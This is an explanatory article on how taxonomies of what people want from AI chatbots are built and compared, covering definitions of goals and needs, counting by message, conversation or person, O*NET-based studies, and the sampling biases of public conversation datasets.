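# Classifying what people want from AI systems: how taxonomies of user goals and needs are built, checked and used

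## What is being classified: goals, needs, intents and actions

A taxonomy of user goals and needs is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting what people do with AI systems or want from them. Chatbot companies and academic researchers build these taxonomies, mostly by reading stored conversations or having a language model read them. The finished categories, such as asking for a fact, editing a text or chatting, tend to look obvious. Most of the difficulty comes earlier, because people use the same few words (goal, need, intent, task) for different things, and a conversation log contains direct evidence of only some of those things.

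### One message taken apart

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) includes a conversation in which someone with a job asks a chatbot whether it is possible to quit and retake the college entrance exam.

The *topic* of that message, what it is about, is education or careers, depending on the list of topics used. The *user action*, what the user observably asks the system to do, is to judge whether a plan is feasible. TUNA, the taxonomy in the paper, has a category for this called "feasibility assessment". Anyone can check both labels against the text of the message.

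The *user goal* is the result the person is trying to reach, and it may lie well outside the conversation. It isn't clear from the opening message, where the person might want a different career, a way out of a bad job, or a degree to please a parent. The person only mentions wanting to study medicine three messages later.

*User needs* are what the person requires from the system to be well served, whether or not they ask for it. This person mentions regretting their degree subject, and later being afraid of not getting into the famous universities the chatbot has listed, so they probably need a frank estimate of their chances and perhaps some reassurance. Somebody about to give up a salary presumably also needs to think about money, which none of their printed messages mentions. Calling that a need involves a judgement about what would be good for them, which can't be settled by rereading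 the message.

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) draws on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four levels of a question: a need the person cannot yet put into words, a conscious but ill-defined need, a formal statement of the need, and the question as the person rewords it to suit what the library's files can provide. Librarians usually receive the last version, and Taylor wrote that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". One request for a directory address turned into a search on molds, and a question about whether a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. The librarians dealt with this by asking people why they wanted the information, which an analyst working from a log cannot do.

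Asking people what they need might not be enough. Wilson, in *On User Studies and Information Needs* (1981), argued that people seek information to satisfy other needs, some of them emotional, and that they may not be aware of these. Someone who asks a superior a question may care more about approval than about the answer. According to a 1996 review, *Information behaviour, an interdisciplinary perspective*, a need exists only in the mind of the person who has it and is "not directly accessible to an observer", so researchers have to deduce it from behaviour or rely on the person's own report.

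Goals are somewhat easier to identify, since people sometimes state them, as the would-be medical student did. But Kilian and Elsweiler (2026), in *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, point out that requests to chat systems, like search queries, can leave out the larger task that prompted them. They interviewed eight information-desk workers at Munich Airport instead of relying on logs, and found that even "Where is ...?" is ambiguous, because some travellers want a location and others want directions.

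Identifying an action from the text is easier, though not foolproof. "Show me data analysis with pandas" (a programming library) could be a request for code, instructions or an example. A message like "give me 10 more" is unclear on its own, so *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, gave its labelling model three other messages from the same conversation as context. Shelby and colleagues themselves classify a request for simple malware as "functional content generation" in one passage and "creative content generation" in another. But people can debate such cases by pointing to the text, which they mostly can't do with an unstated goal.

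Topic and action also vary independently. "How does the 'ILOVEYOU' malware work?" and "Write me code for a simple malware" share a topic, but a safety team would want to treat them differently. Many studies therefore label topic and action as separate *dimensions*, meaning separate questions by which to classify the same item. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorts each conversation by a list of 24 topics and, separately, by whether the user is mainly asking, doing or expressing.

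*Intent* has the least consistent meaning of these words. In general it means the purpose an analyst infers behind a message, but papers on chatbots often use it for something closer to a user action. Kilian and Elsweiler list "query intent", "search intent", "question intent" and "user goal" as names in use for the same line of research. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) defines intent as the "topic-independent task" a user is attempting. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of information-seeking, sorts user intents into information seeking, content creation, coding, "no request" and "not English", although the last describes a message's language, not an intent. Readers therefore have to check how a paper defines its intents before concluding anything about what users wanted.

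### Broder's three kinds of web search

The best-known ancestor of these schemes comes from web search. Research on information retrieval had long assumed that a person searches because they lack some piece of information. Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), pointed out that on the web this is often false. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably just wants the bus company's site. He divided searches into three classes:

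- Navigational: the person wants to reach a particular site.
- Informational: the person wants information that they assume is on one or more web pages.
- Transactional: the person wants to carry out some activity on the web, such as shopping or downloading a file.

Broder estimated how common each was in two ways, both using AltaVista, the search engine where he had worked. One was a pop-up survey shown to random users between June and November 2001. About one in ten responded, which gave 3,190 valid returns, and 24.5% said they wanted a specific site they already had in mind. He could not find a simple question to separate the other two classes. He first counted the people who said they were shopping on the web or wanted to download something, which put transactional searches at more than 22%. He then compared a sample of 200 queries with the users' descriptions of what they were seeking,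 and raised the estimate to 36%. He assumed the rest, an estimated 39%, were informational.

For the other method, he drew 1,000 queries at random from the log, removed the non-English and sexual ones, and classified the first 400 of the remainder by hand. He classified 20% as navigational, 30% as transactional and 48% as informational, again using informational as the leftover class.

The two sets of figures agree in outline, but they are too unreliable to support much more than that. The survey respondents selected themselves, and under 1% of their queries had sexual content, compared with about 12% in the log. The log figures depend on inferring intent from queries, which Broder wrote is "usually a wild guess". He stated outright that the taxonomy does not assume anyone can do this with certainty, a warning that people who used his three classes did not always repeat.

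Later counts came out differently. Rose and Levinson (2004), in *Understanding User Goals In Web Search*, complained that earlier work had studied how people search and what for, but not why. They classified queries by hand and found that navigational searches were less common than people generally believed. Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008) used a program to sort more than a million and a half queries into Broder's three classes. It put over 80% in the informational class, compared with the earlier 48%, and about 10% in each of the others. Users may have changed in the meantime, but so had the procedure for assigning queries to classes, and different rules can produce very different results even when the classes have the same names. The program was also only 74% accurate when checked against 400 queries that the researchers had coded by hand. They reported that the intent in the remaining cases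 was vague or had several sides.

### Dialogue acts and Bloom's levels

Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, treats saying something as a way of doing something, such as asking, promising or apologizing. Linguists call the label for an utterance's function a *dialogue act*. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000), Stolcke, Ries and colleagues worked with 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers, in which eight linguistics students had given each of 205,000 utterances one of 42 labels. Plain statements made up 36% and "backchannels", the "uh-huh" that tells a speaker to carry on, another 19%. Two labellers agreed 84% of the time, or 0.80 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, so people can apply such labels quite consistently. However, the labels are superficial. The question about retaking the exam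 would get the same label, yes-no question, as "Do you have to have any special training?" In *Towards a Model for Spoken Conversational Search* (2019), Trippas, Spina and colleagues found such general schemes too coarse even for people searching by voice, because labels such as "info-request" cover so much, and they built a finer scheme.

A third way of labelling comes from educational psychology. In 1956 Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published an ordering of the thinking skills involved in learning, and a 2001 revision gives the levels as remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Researchers use these levels to measure how demanding a task is. Trippas and colleagues, for example, chose search tasks at three of the levels for their laboratory study, and others have applied the levels to what people ask of chatbots. The exam question would probably be labelled "evaluate",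 since it calls for a judgement about a plan. Bloom's levels describe what a learner can do, but a chatbot user who asks for a finished essay has left the "create" part to the machine, so the label describes the work requested much more than the user's own thinking.

### What goes missing in a chatbot conversation

None of these schemes was made for general-purpose chatbots, and the mismatch shows when they are applied to real messages. Shelby and colleagues print one conversation in which a user tells the chatbot to act as a babysitter for boys aged four to eight, asks it to invent a game, and then objects that the game is too hard. In another, the user declines all help and asks to chat. A plausible labelling of four of these messages follows.

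| Message | Broder's class | Dialogue act | Bloom's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "act as a babysitter" | none | directive | none |
| "invent a game for two" | transactional, at a stretch | directive | create |
| "it's hard for a 4yo" | none | statement or opinion | evaluate, at a stretch |
| "can we just chat?" | none | yes-no question | none |

Broder's classes are for users who want something that already exists on the web, so none of them properly fits a request to make something new. Dialogue acts can label every message in the table, but inventing a game and playing a babysitter get the same label, as would translation and debugging. Bloom's taxonomy classifies the game request well but has no level for setting a persona.

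The telephone scheme only partly covers repair, the work people do when an exchange has gone wrong. It has a label for signalling that one has not understood ("Excuse me?"), which covers about 0.1% of utterances, but it has no way to mark "it's hard for a 4yo" as a correction of the last answer and an implied request for another. Such follow-ups are common with chatbots. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that, in three public collections of chatbot conversations, between 18% and 33% of conversations contain a retry or revision of an earlier task. Some of those users will simply have changed their minds, so the figures overstate misunderstanding, but they also omit people who gave up and left without replying.

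Talking for company causes a different problem, because there may be no task to find. The user who asked to chat went on for 41 messages. Labelling each message by dialogue act would not show that the chat itself was the point. Schemes that assume a task can do worse, because they can count a greeting as a failure. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops over time, used a language model to judge whether each conversation had completed the user's main task. When people checked the labels, they found that many of the "incomplete" conversations had no concrete task, and that in some the user had only said "Hi". The researchers therefore treated the measure as a sign of how concrete the task was.

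### Three uses

Whether such gaps matter depends on what someone wants the taxonomy for. Three uses supply the yardstick: harm analysis, design and testing.

Harm analysis means working out which kinds of use are associated with which kinds of harm, and who is harmed. The two malware questions show that topic alone is not enough for this. Action alone is not enough either, because different uses can involve the same sequence of actions, as when Shelby and colleagues compare a user who has the chatbot play a babysitter and invent a game with one who has it play an extremist and write a manifesto.

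A category used for design has to identify something a team could build or change. For example, many chatbots have a "regenerate" button for a request that users were already typing out. Unspoken needs matter more for design than for any other purpose, but they are also the hardest to find in a log. A designer could not tell from the exam-taker's first message that the person is frightened.

Testers need categories from which to draw test cases. Many benchmarks isolate a single task, such as summarizing or translating, but people routinely combine several requests in one message. For example, a user might ask an AI to play a pirate, use bullet points and compare a galleon with a frigate. A good taxonomy lets testers see which of these actions, and which combinations of them, existing tests don't cover.

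## Deciding what the taxonomy is for and what gets a label

Once a team knows whether it wants to study harm, improve a design or write tests, it still has to make several choices before it reads any conversations, and these can change the results as much as the data do. It has to decide what question to answer with the categories, whether to label messages, conversations or people, how many labels each can have, how many dimensions and levels to use, and whether to write new categories or borrow an official list.

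The example here is an invented conversation. A tenant pastes a clause from her rental contract into a chatbot and asks what it means. She then asks for a letter giving her landlord notice, complains that the draft sounds too cold, and mentions that she is nervous about moving.

### The organizing question

Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, reviewed 40 documents and found seven kinds of question that people ask about AI use: who uses it, which system, where, when, what for, why, and how. The tenant's conversation could be classified by any of the last three. "What for" gives a category like writing letters, "why" one like avoiding a lawyer's fee, and "how" one like refining a draft over several messages. A list that mixes these has no rule for choosing between them, so two careful labellers could label the conversation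 differently without either being wrong. TUNA avoids this by basing all its categories on what the user is doing in the exchange.

A taxonomy can also easily drift from what people do to what a system could do. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 documents from six AI developers and found more information about potential uses than about actual ones. In 39% of the documents, what the systems were for was described in terms of abstract capabilities such as reasoning. Reasoning is not usually a person's goal in opening a chatbot, so a category like that is little help to a designer.

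The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a different question: what does the AI contribute to the outcome a person wants? Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024), in *AI Use Taxonomy*, list sixteen "human-AI activities":

- content creation, content synthesis, information retrieval, image analysis
- decision making, recommendation, prediction, personalization
- detection, discovery, monitoring, performance improvement
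- digital assistance, process automation, robotic automation, vehicular automation

They left out techniques, such as neural networks, and domains, such as medicine. Techniques change quickly and AI keeps moving into new fields, so a list built on either would soon need rewriting. They also hoped that lessons about evaluating an activity in one domain would apply in others, so that someone who has worked out how to test a system for monitoring wildfires could help someone monitoring something else.

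The taxonomy doesn't follow the rule perfectly. Image analysis depends on the kind of data, and Theofanos and colleagues acknowledge that the robot and vehicle categories are at a different level of abstraction from the rest. A bigger problem for classifying chatbot use is "digital assistance", which covers responding to commands and questions conversationally. That includes everything the tenant did and nearly everything anyone does with a chatbot. The NIST team drew its list from common industry uses and checked it against catalogues of government AI projects, not chat logs. The list can be used to tell a chatbot from a wildfire monitor, but it does little on its own to distinguish between chatbot conversations.

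### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the thing that gets a label. The table shows plausible labels for the tenant for three units of analysis, assuming she is a programmer who mostly uses the chatbot for her job.

| What gets the label | Topic | User action | Work or personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | rental contracts | explain a text | personal |
| Message 2 | ending a lease | draft a letter | personal |
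| Message 3 | unclear on its own | revise a draft | unclear on its own |
| Message 4 | moving house | none | personal |
| Whole conversation | ending a lease | draft a letter | personal |
| The tenant, over a month | software | write code | work |

Labelling messages keeps the most detail, which suits testers who need realistic requests, but short messages are often meaningless without the ones before them. A conversation label is usually closer to what the person came for, but it leaves out details. Here it omits the request for an explanation and the nervousness, and a safety team might care most about the nervousness. Labelling people suits questions about who uses a system and how their habits change, though it loses the detail about the lease. Some companies also label sessions, which in tools that carry out long tasks can include hours of work by the AI after a single instruction.

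The unit matters again when someone counts. Suppose four people use a chatbot for a week.

| Person | Coding conversations | Messages in them | Other conversations | Messages in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 40 | 6 | 10 |

Coding makes up 80% of the messages (40 of 50), 40% of the conversations (4 of 10), and 25% of the people (Ana). The average person's share of conversations about coding is 20%, because coding is four-fifths of Ana's conversations and none of anyone else's. All four figures are correct. A company planning its computing capacity would probably start from messages, while someone asking how many people a faulty coding feature could affect needs the count of people. A headline that says only that coding is 80% of "use" can mislead readers because it doesn't tell them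 the figure is a share of messages.

Counting conversations and counting accounts can give similar results. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer Anthropic, by the occupations whose tasks they resembled. They worried that programmers might inflate their share by opening many short conversations, but counting accounts instead made minimal difference to the broad occupational groups. That check doesn't cover counting by message, which is likely to make a larger difference. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat conversation producing a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median session producing one in Claude Code, its programming tool, has a single human prompt. Counting by message would therefore give much the same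 product about thirteen times as much weight in chat as in Claude Code.

Labels for people also can't replace labels for what they do. In the same report, 23% of survey respondents had management jobs, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. The respondents aren't a representative sample of users, but Anthropic interprets the gap to mean that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

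### One label or several

The table above gave the whole conversation a single action, drafting a letter. Single labels are easy to count and add up to 100%, but choosing one may be almost arbitrary. Handa and colleagues used single labels, matching each conversation to one task in O\*NET, the US government-sponsored database of occupations and their tasks. They got similar overall results when they allowed up to three tasks, so using one probably did little harm for studying broad economic patterns. It would do more harm to a tester looking for combinations of requests, because a single label doesn't record them.

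The alternative is to give each conversation every label that fits. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Its labels were O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. On average, a conversation had about three labels for what the user wanted and six for what the AI did.

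When a conversation can have several labels, those with more labels count for more unless the labels are weighted. Tomlinson and colleagues split each conversation equally among its labels. If the tenant's conversation has three labels (explaining, drafting and revising), each gets a third. An activity's share is then the sum of its fractions divided by the number of labelled conversations. *AI in the Enterprise* used the same method and reports 176,803 labels for user goals and 342,471 for the AI's actions, so raw counts would make the AI's side look about twice as large.

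Equal splitting has its own weakness because it counts a passing remark as much as the main request. An activity's share can also fall because the labeller starts noticing more of the other activities alongside it, even if what people do hasn't changed.

### Separate dimensions

It is usually better to make the type of output one dimension and the purpose another than to put "personal letter", "work letter" and "letter for a course" in one long list of categories. Anthropic labels the main output of a conversation with one of more than 30 types, its purpose as work, personal or coursework, and the AI's autonomy on a five-point scale. These roughly 40 categories yield at least 450 combinations. Separate labels are useful because the purpose is often hard to infer from the output alone. For example, 44% of the conversations producing plans or strategies were for work and 49% were personal.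 But each dimension adds a judgement that can be wrong, and many of the combinations will contain too few conversations to analyse.

Tomlinson and colleagues separated the work activity the user wants to accomplish from the work activity the AI performs to help. Most earlier schemes had merged the two. In her first message, the tenant wants to understand a contract, and the AI explains it. A language model summarized each side of a conversation separately in the style of an O\*NET entry, then decided which of the 332 activities matched it.

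In 40% of conversations, the user and the AI had no activity in common. In 96%, more activities were unique to one side than shared. Users mostly wanted to learn, communicate, teach or write, while the AI mostly provided, explained, taught, assisted and responded.

Much of the difference probably comes from the categories, because when one party learns the other teaches, and O\*NET has separate entries for learning and teaching. The 40% figure therefore isn't the share of conversations in which Copilot did the wrong thing. Labelling error may add to the difference. When people checked 195 conversations, two human labellers agreed at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and humans and the program agreed at only 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to unclear boundaries between activities. The user's goal and Copilot's action could therefore get different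 but neighbouring labels partly by accident.

Their "user goal" is also only an activity, such as understanding a contract, and not the tenant's real aim of living somewhere else.

The split is still useful. It suggested that media and finance workers are more likely to hand tasks over to AI, while people in food preparation are more likely to use it as an assistant for work they do themselves. A study that recorded only one side would have missed this difference. But Tomlinson and colleagues warn against using the split to forecast job losses. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because banks could open more branches.

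### Delegating and working together

Handa and colleagues at Anthropic addressed the same issue by sorting conversations into five patterns of collaboration, which they divided into two groups.

| Pattern | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task with little further interaction | automation |
| Feedback loop | The user relays results, such as error messages, until the task is done | automation |
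| Task iteration | The user and the AI refine something together | augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks the AI to check their own work | augmentation |

In the December 2024 sample, 57% of conversations were classified as augmentation and 43% as automation. Over the next eight months, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% and automation overtook augmentation, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). By November 2025 augmentation was more common again, at 52% to 45%, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026).

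Those swings are small compared with the effect of moving a pattern from one group to the other. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) used Anthropic's data on 3,364 task-level patterns and reported 78.7% augmentation, which it took as evidence against AI being a "job killer". It counted feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would leave augmentation at 46.2%. Either grouping is defensible, since a programmer who pastes in one error message after another is involved but may not be contributing much. Readers need the figures for all five patterns to judge for themselves.

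The boundary between the patterns isn't stable either. In 2025, the example of a feedback loop was a user reporting successive errors in a script, and the example of task iteration was a user asking for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated a feedback loop with a user who asks for edits to an email and then wants it more casual. The tenant's complaint that her letter was too cold would look like augmentation by the 2025 examples and automation by the 2026 one. The classifier may not have changed, but anyone would struggle to reproduce its labels from the published descriptions.

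No scheme of this kind can detect what people do with an answer outside the chat window. Handa and colleagues point out that people may edit the answer after copying it out, so a conversation that looks like pure delegation might be followed by an hour of the user's own work.

### How many levels

A taxonomy with several levels lets researchers answer both broad and narrow questions with the same data. NIST's list has one level, while O\*NET groups roughly 19,000 tasks into about 2,000 detailed activities, then 332 intermediate ones, then 41 general ones. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 332 intermediate activities because they are specific enough to be informative but general enough to apply across occupations.

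Anthropic wanted to label conversations with individual O\*NET tasks, but the full list was too long to fit in a prompt. Handa and colleagues therefore had Claude build a tree with 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom, and then work down it for each conversation. In a hand check of 150 conversations, the label was acceptable 95.3% of the time at the top, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. Being acceptable is an easier standard than being the best label available. Accuracy fell as the labels became more detailed, though perhaps less than one might expect with nearly 20,000 options.

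Researchers often label at the finest level and add up from there, because confusing two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the total for a parent category that contains both. This works only if similar tasks share a parent. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) shows that O\*NET sometimes puts similar tasks under different parents. Inspecting equipment comes under inspecting, inspecting operational processes comes under monitoring, and taking equipment apart to inspect it comes under handling and moving objects. A total for AI use in inspection based on the 41 general activities would therefore miss part of it.

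### Borrowing an official list

O\*NET is especially useful because it links conversations to job statistics. Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, and could compare that share with the roughly 4% of US workers in those occupations. If they had made up their own categories, they would have had no employment figures to compare with.

But databases like O\*NET are mainly meant to help people find work and plan careers, and O\*NET's tasks describe what employees do, not what someone might ask a machine to do. Many tasks bundle several activities, such as "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies", and a chatbot might help with only one of them, so Cai and colleagues broke the tasks down into 15,989 single activities. O\*NET is also centred on the US, is slow to include new kinds of work, and leaves out housework and volunteering.

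Personal requests cause the most confusion. Anthropic's initial screening kept any conversation that could possibly involve an occupational task, and 23% of those it kept were not work. Handa and colleagues found that personal meal planning matched the tasks of dietitians and holiday planning those of travel agents. The tenant's request would probably match the tasks of a lawyer or paralegal. That label is a fair description of the help she got, but it isn't evidence that lawyers are using the chatbot.

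The American Time Use Survey provides categories for life outside work. Since 2003, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has asked people to recall everything they did over 24 hours, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. (*Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, 2026). Each activity gets a six-digit code, and the first two digits place it in one of seventeen major categories, such as personal care or eating and drinking (*Origins of Face-to-face Interaction with Kin in US Cities*, 2023). Google's ATLAS study matched non-work requests to these activities, and Search Engine Journal reports that people ask about paperwork, health and money far more often than they deal with them.

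That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a survey of hours measures how people spend their time and a log of requests measures what they ask for. The tenant might spend five minutes on her letter and a whole weekend carrying boxes, but ask a chatbot only about the letter. Comparing the two does show where people want help, which the hours alone would not.

New categories fit the data better and can cover things no official list has, such as setting a persona or correcting the last answer, but every team ends up with different ones. A study can use both new and official categories, since labels on separate dimensions don't interfere with each other. OpenAI, for example, applied its own list of topics and O\*NET to the same messages.

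### Three companies and one database

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all use O\*NET, but their methods differ considerably, which may make their results hard to compare. The table below combines Cai and colleagues' comparison of the methods with details from the companies' own papers.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | conversation | conversation | one message per sampled conversation, read in context |
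| O\*NET level | tasks, then occupations | 332 intermediate activities | intermediate activities, reported as general ones |
| Labels | the best fit | all that fit, for user and AI separately | the best fit |
| Sample | possibly occupational, consumer accounts | US only | consumer accounts |

Even the comparison by Cai and colleagues obscures some of these differences. They describe Microsoft as picking the best-fitting activity for each conversation, but Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft kept every activity that matched. They also describe OpenAI as mapping conversations, but it labelled single messages.

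OpenAI's September 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, while Anthropic assigned 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. These percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured a topic as a share of all sampled messages, while Anthropic measured a group of occupations as a share of conversations that had already passed a test for looking like work. Some of the gap is real, because Claude attracts more programmers, but it's impossible to tell from the published numbers how much would remain if both studies used the same method.

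Microsoft's shares are hard to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Explaining something often accompanies another activity, so Microsoft's method credits it with a fraction of many conversations, while a method that counts only the best fit could repeatedly leave it out. OpenAI's general activities can't be converted into Anthropic's occupations because most of them occur in many jobs. Only Microsoft separately counts what the AI does.

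All three studies found, despite their different methods, that people mainly use these chatbots for work with information, such as writing, programming, and finding or explaining things. A more detailed comparison would require relabelling all three sets of conversations in the same way, which outsiders can't do. Microsoft, for instance, has published totals for each activity and occupation, but for legal and privacy reasons it can't release the conversations.

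## Choosing the conversations and other evidence

Only the companies that run chatbots have complete conversation logs, and they rarely let anyone else read them. Other researchers use public collections of conversations, donated chat histories, volunteer panels, surveys, or posts in which people describe how they use AI. All of these sources, including the companies' logs, leave some people out. Those people often want different things from the people included, so the choice of source can affect which categories a team thinks of and how common each one looks.

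### Company logs

The main advantage of a company's logs is that they include dull requests that nobody would bother to post about. They are also very large. Nordqvist (2026), in *What Google's new AI study tells us*, reports that Google's ATLAS study covers 15 million conversations from over 150 countries. Some come from AI Mode in Google's search engine, so the study can include people who never open a separate chatbot.

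Companies usually analyse only some of their users' conversations. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* sampled messages from consumer accounts. It excluded business and education accounts, under-18s and people who weren't logged in, according to United Nations University. The Decoder reports that it also excluded deleted accounts, banned accounts and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training.

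Because of these exclusions, the sample undercounts schoolwork and confidential office work. It may also undercount sensitive conversations, if people who have them are more likely to opt out. For harm analysis, excluding banned accounts could matter most, since some of those users were presumably banned for misuse. The tenant with the rental contract would be in the sample if she used her own account, but not if she used her employer's.

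The dates of a sample also affect how common each goal appears. Anthropic drew a million Claude chat conversations for its September 2025 report from a single week, August 4 to 11. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a year-long study of ChatGPT conversations in the United States, found that questions about schoolwork fall in summer and rise again in late August. Claude has different users, but an early August sample probably makes coursework look rarer than it is over a whole year.

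Outsiders have little chance to check any of this. The first report of OpenAI's Signals project describes the company's policy as "We share patterns, not people". Anthropic has let some academics put their own questions to its data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports their work with Anthropic on a random sample of 249,834 Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built to summarize conversations so that no one has to read them. The company also reviewed every output before releasing it, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but outsiders who suspect that a category combines two different goals can't read the conversations to find out.

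### WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT

Many taxonomies start from public collections of conversations because anyone can download and reread them. Three of these collections are used very often.

*WildChat* comes from free chat pages on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Visitors could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 there if they agreed to let the researchers collect and share their conversations. The collection contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). People who were content with ChatGPT's own website had little reason to use these pages, so the collection probably overrepresents technically minded users and people who wanted free access to GPT-4.

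*LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models between April and August 2023, on Chatbot Arena and the demonstration site for a model called Vicuna. On Chatbot Arena, visitors can put the same question to two models and compare the answers. Some visitors come to test a model, and the riddles they use to do so don't reflect needs in their own lives. Before releasing the collection, the researchers removed conversations containing personal information, which probably excluded letters, CVs and contracts more often than trivia questions.

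*ShareGPT* contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish on ShareGPT.com. People are likely to publish conversations that went well or were funny, and unlikely to publish ones about private matters such as debt. Several versions of the dataset are in circulation. Preparing the data included removing "inappropriate or low-quality" examples and splitting long conversations, so the number of conversations depends on the version.

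In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang used a language model to label English conversations from all three collections with the same categories. A conversation could have several labels. Some of the results are below.

| Share of conversations that include | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a request for advice or recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
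| role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| technology as a topic | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| arts and entertainment as a topic | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| adult or illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

A team that had only ShareGPT would conclude that more than half of conversations involve advice, compared with under a third in either of the other two datasets. Adult content is almost six times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ShareGPT, which is about what one would expect if people don't share those conversations through links they send to friends.

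These figures also depend on how Suh and Chang cleaned the data. They dropped exact duplicates, prompts that followed a common template, and texts that appeared in more than one collection. This removed 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 40% in WildChat, but only 7% in ShareGPT. Whether to remove such repeats depends on the purpose. If one person sends the same template 5,000 times, a company planning its computing capacity should count all 5,000, but a designer who wants to know what people need should probably count it once.

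Researchers also filter out some conversations, and how much this matters depends on what the data is used for. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* leaves out the WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. That is reasonable for a study of how ordinary exchanges go wrong, but the unclassifiable messages are some of the most useful for building a taxonomy, because they show where the categories don't work. A later release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, originally had about 4.8 million conversations, but the public version has about 3.2 million after toxicity filtering. The public version therefore lacks much of the material needed to study harm.

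In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is that people who agree beforehand to let researchers read their chats may behave better than in private. For their own collection, they used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that people had published from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. These users decided to share their conversations only after finishing them, so research can't have influenced what they typed.

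That argument is sound as far as it goes, but people still choose which conversations to publish, which introduces selection bias. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. If being observed made people behave better, WildChat should have had the lower figure. Selection seems to have had the larger effect here, though the products differ as well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that comparisons between its ShareChat and WildChat samples confound collection method, geography and model version.

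### How different the public collections are

Suh and Chang give a reason to doubt that a team could fix such problems by reweighting, which means counting some conversations more heavily until the mix of categories matches that of a better source.

Researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections: two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, ShareChat, a 2025 collection from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with AI models and compare their answers. They hid the AI's replies, deleted text that could reveal the source, such as privacy placeholders, and trained a program to predict which collection each conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. In a test with three collections, accuracy was nearly as high with only the user's first message (68.8%) as with all the user's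 messages (72.5%).

They then picked subsets of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT with similar lengths and the same mix of topics, requests and follow-ups. The program's accuracy at telling two of the collections apart fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the categories miss important differences between the collections.

Matching in the other direction worked much better. When Suh and Chang picked conversations that the program scored alike, without looking at the categories, the difference between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT in what users asked for shrank from 13 points to 1.6. Two random halves of the same collection differ by about 1.3 points. The program's scores therefore reflect most of what the taxonomy describes, as well as a lot that the taxonomy leaves out.

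So reweighting WildChat to match OpenAI's published shares wouldn't make it a substitute for OpenAI's logs. It's less clear how much this matters for a taxonomy. The experiment doesn't identify what the program relies on. It might be spelling, tone or the prompts that were popular in a particular year, and people can phrase the same goal in many ways.

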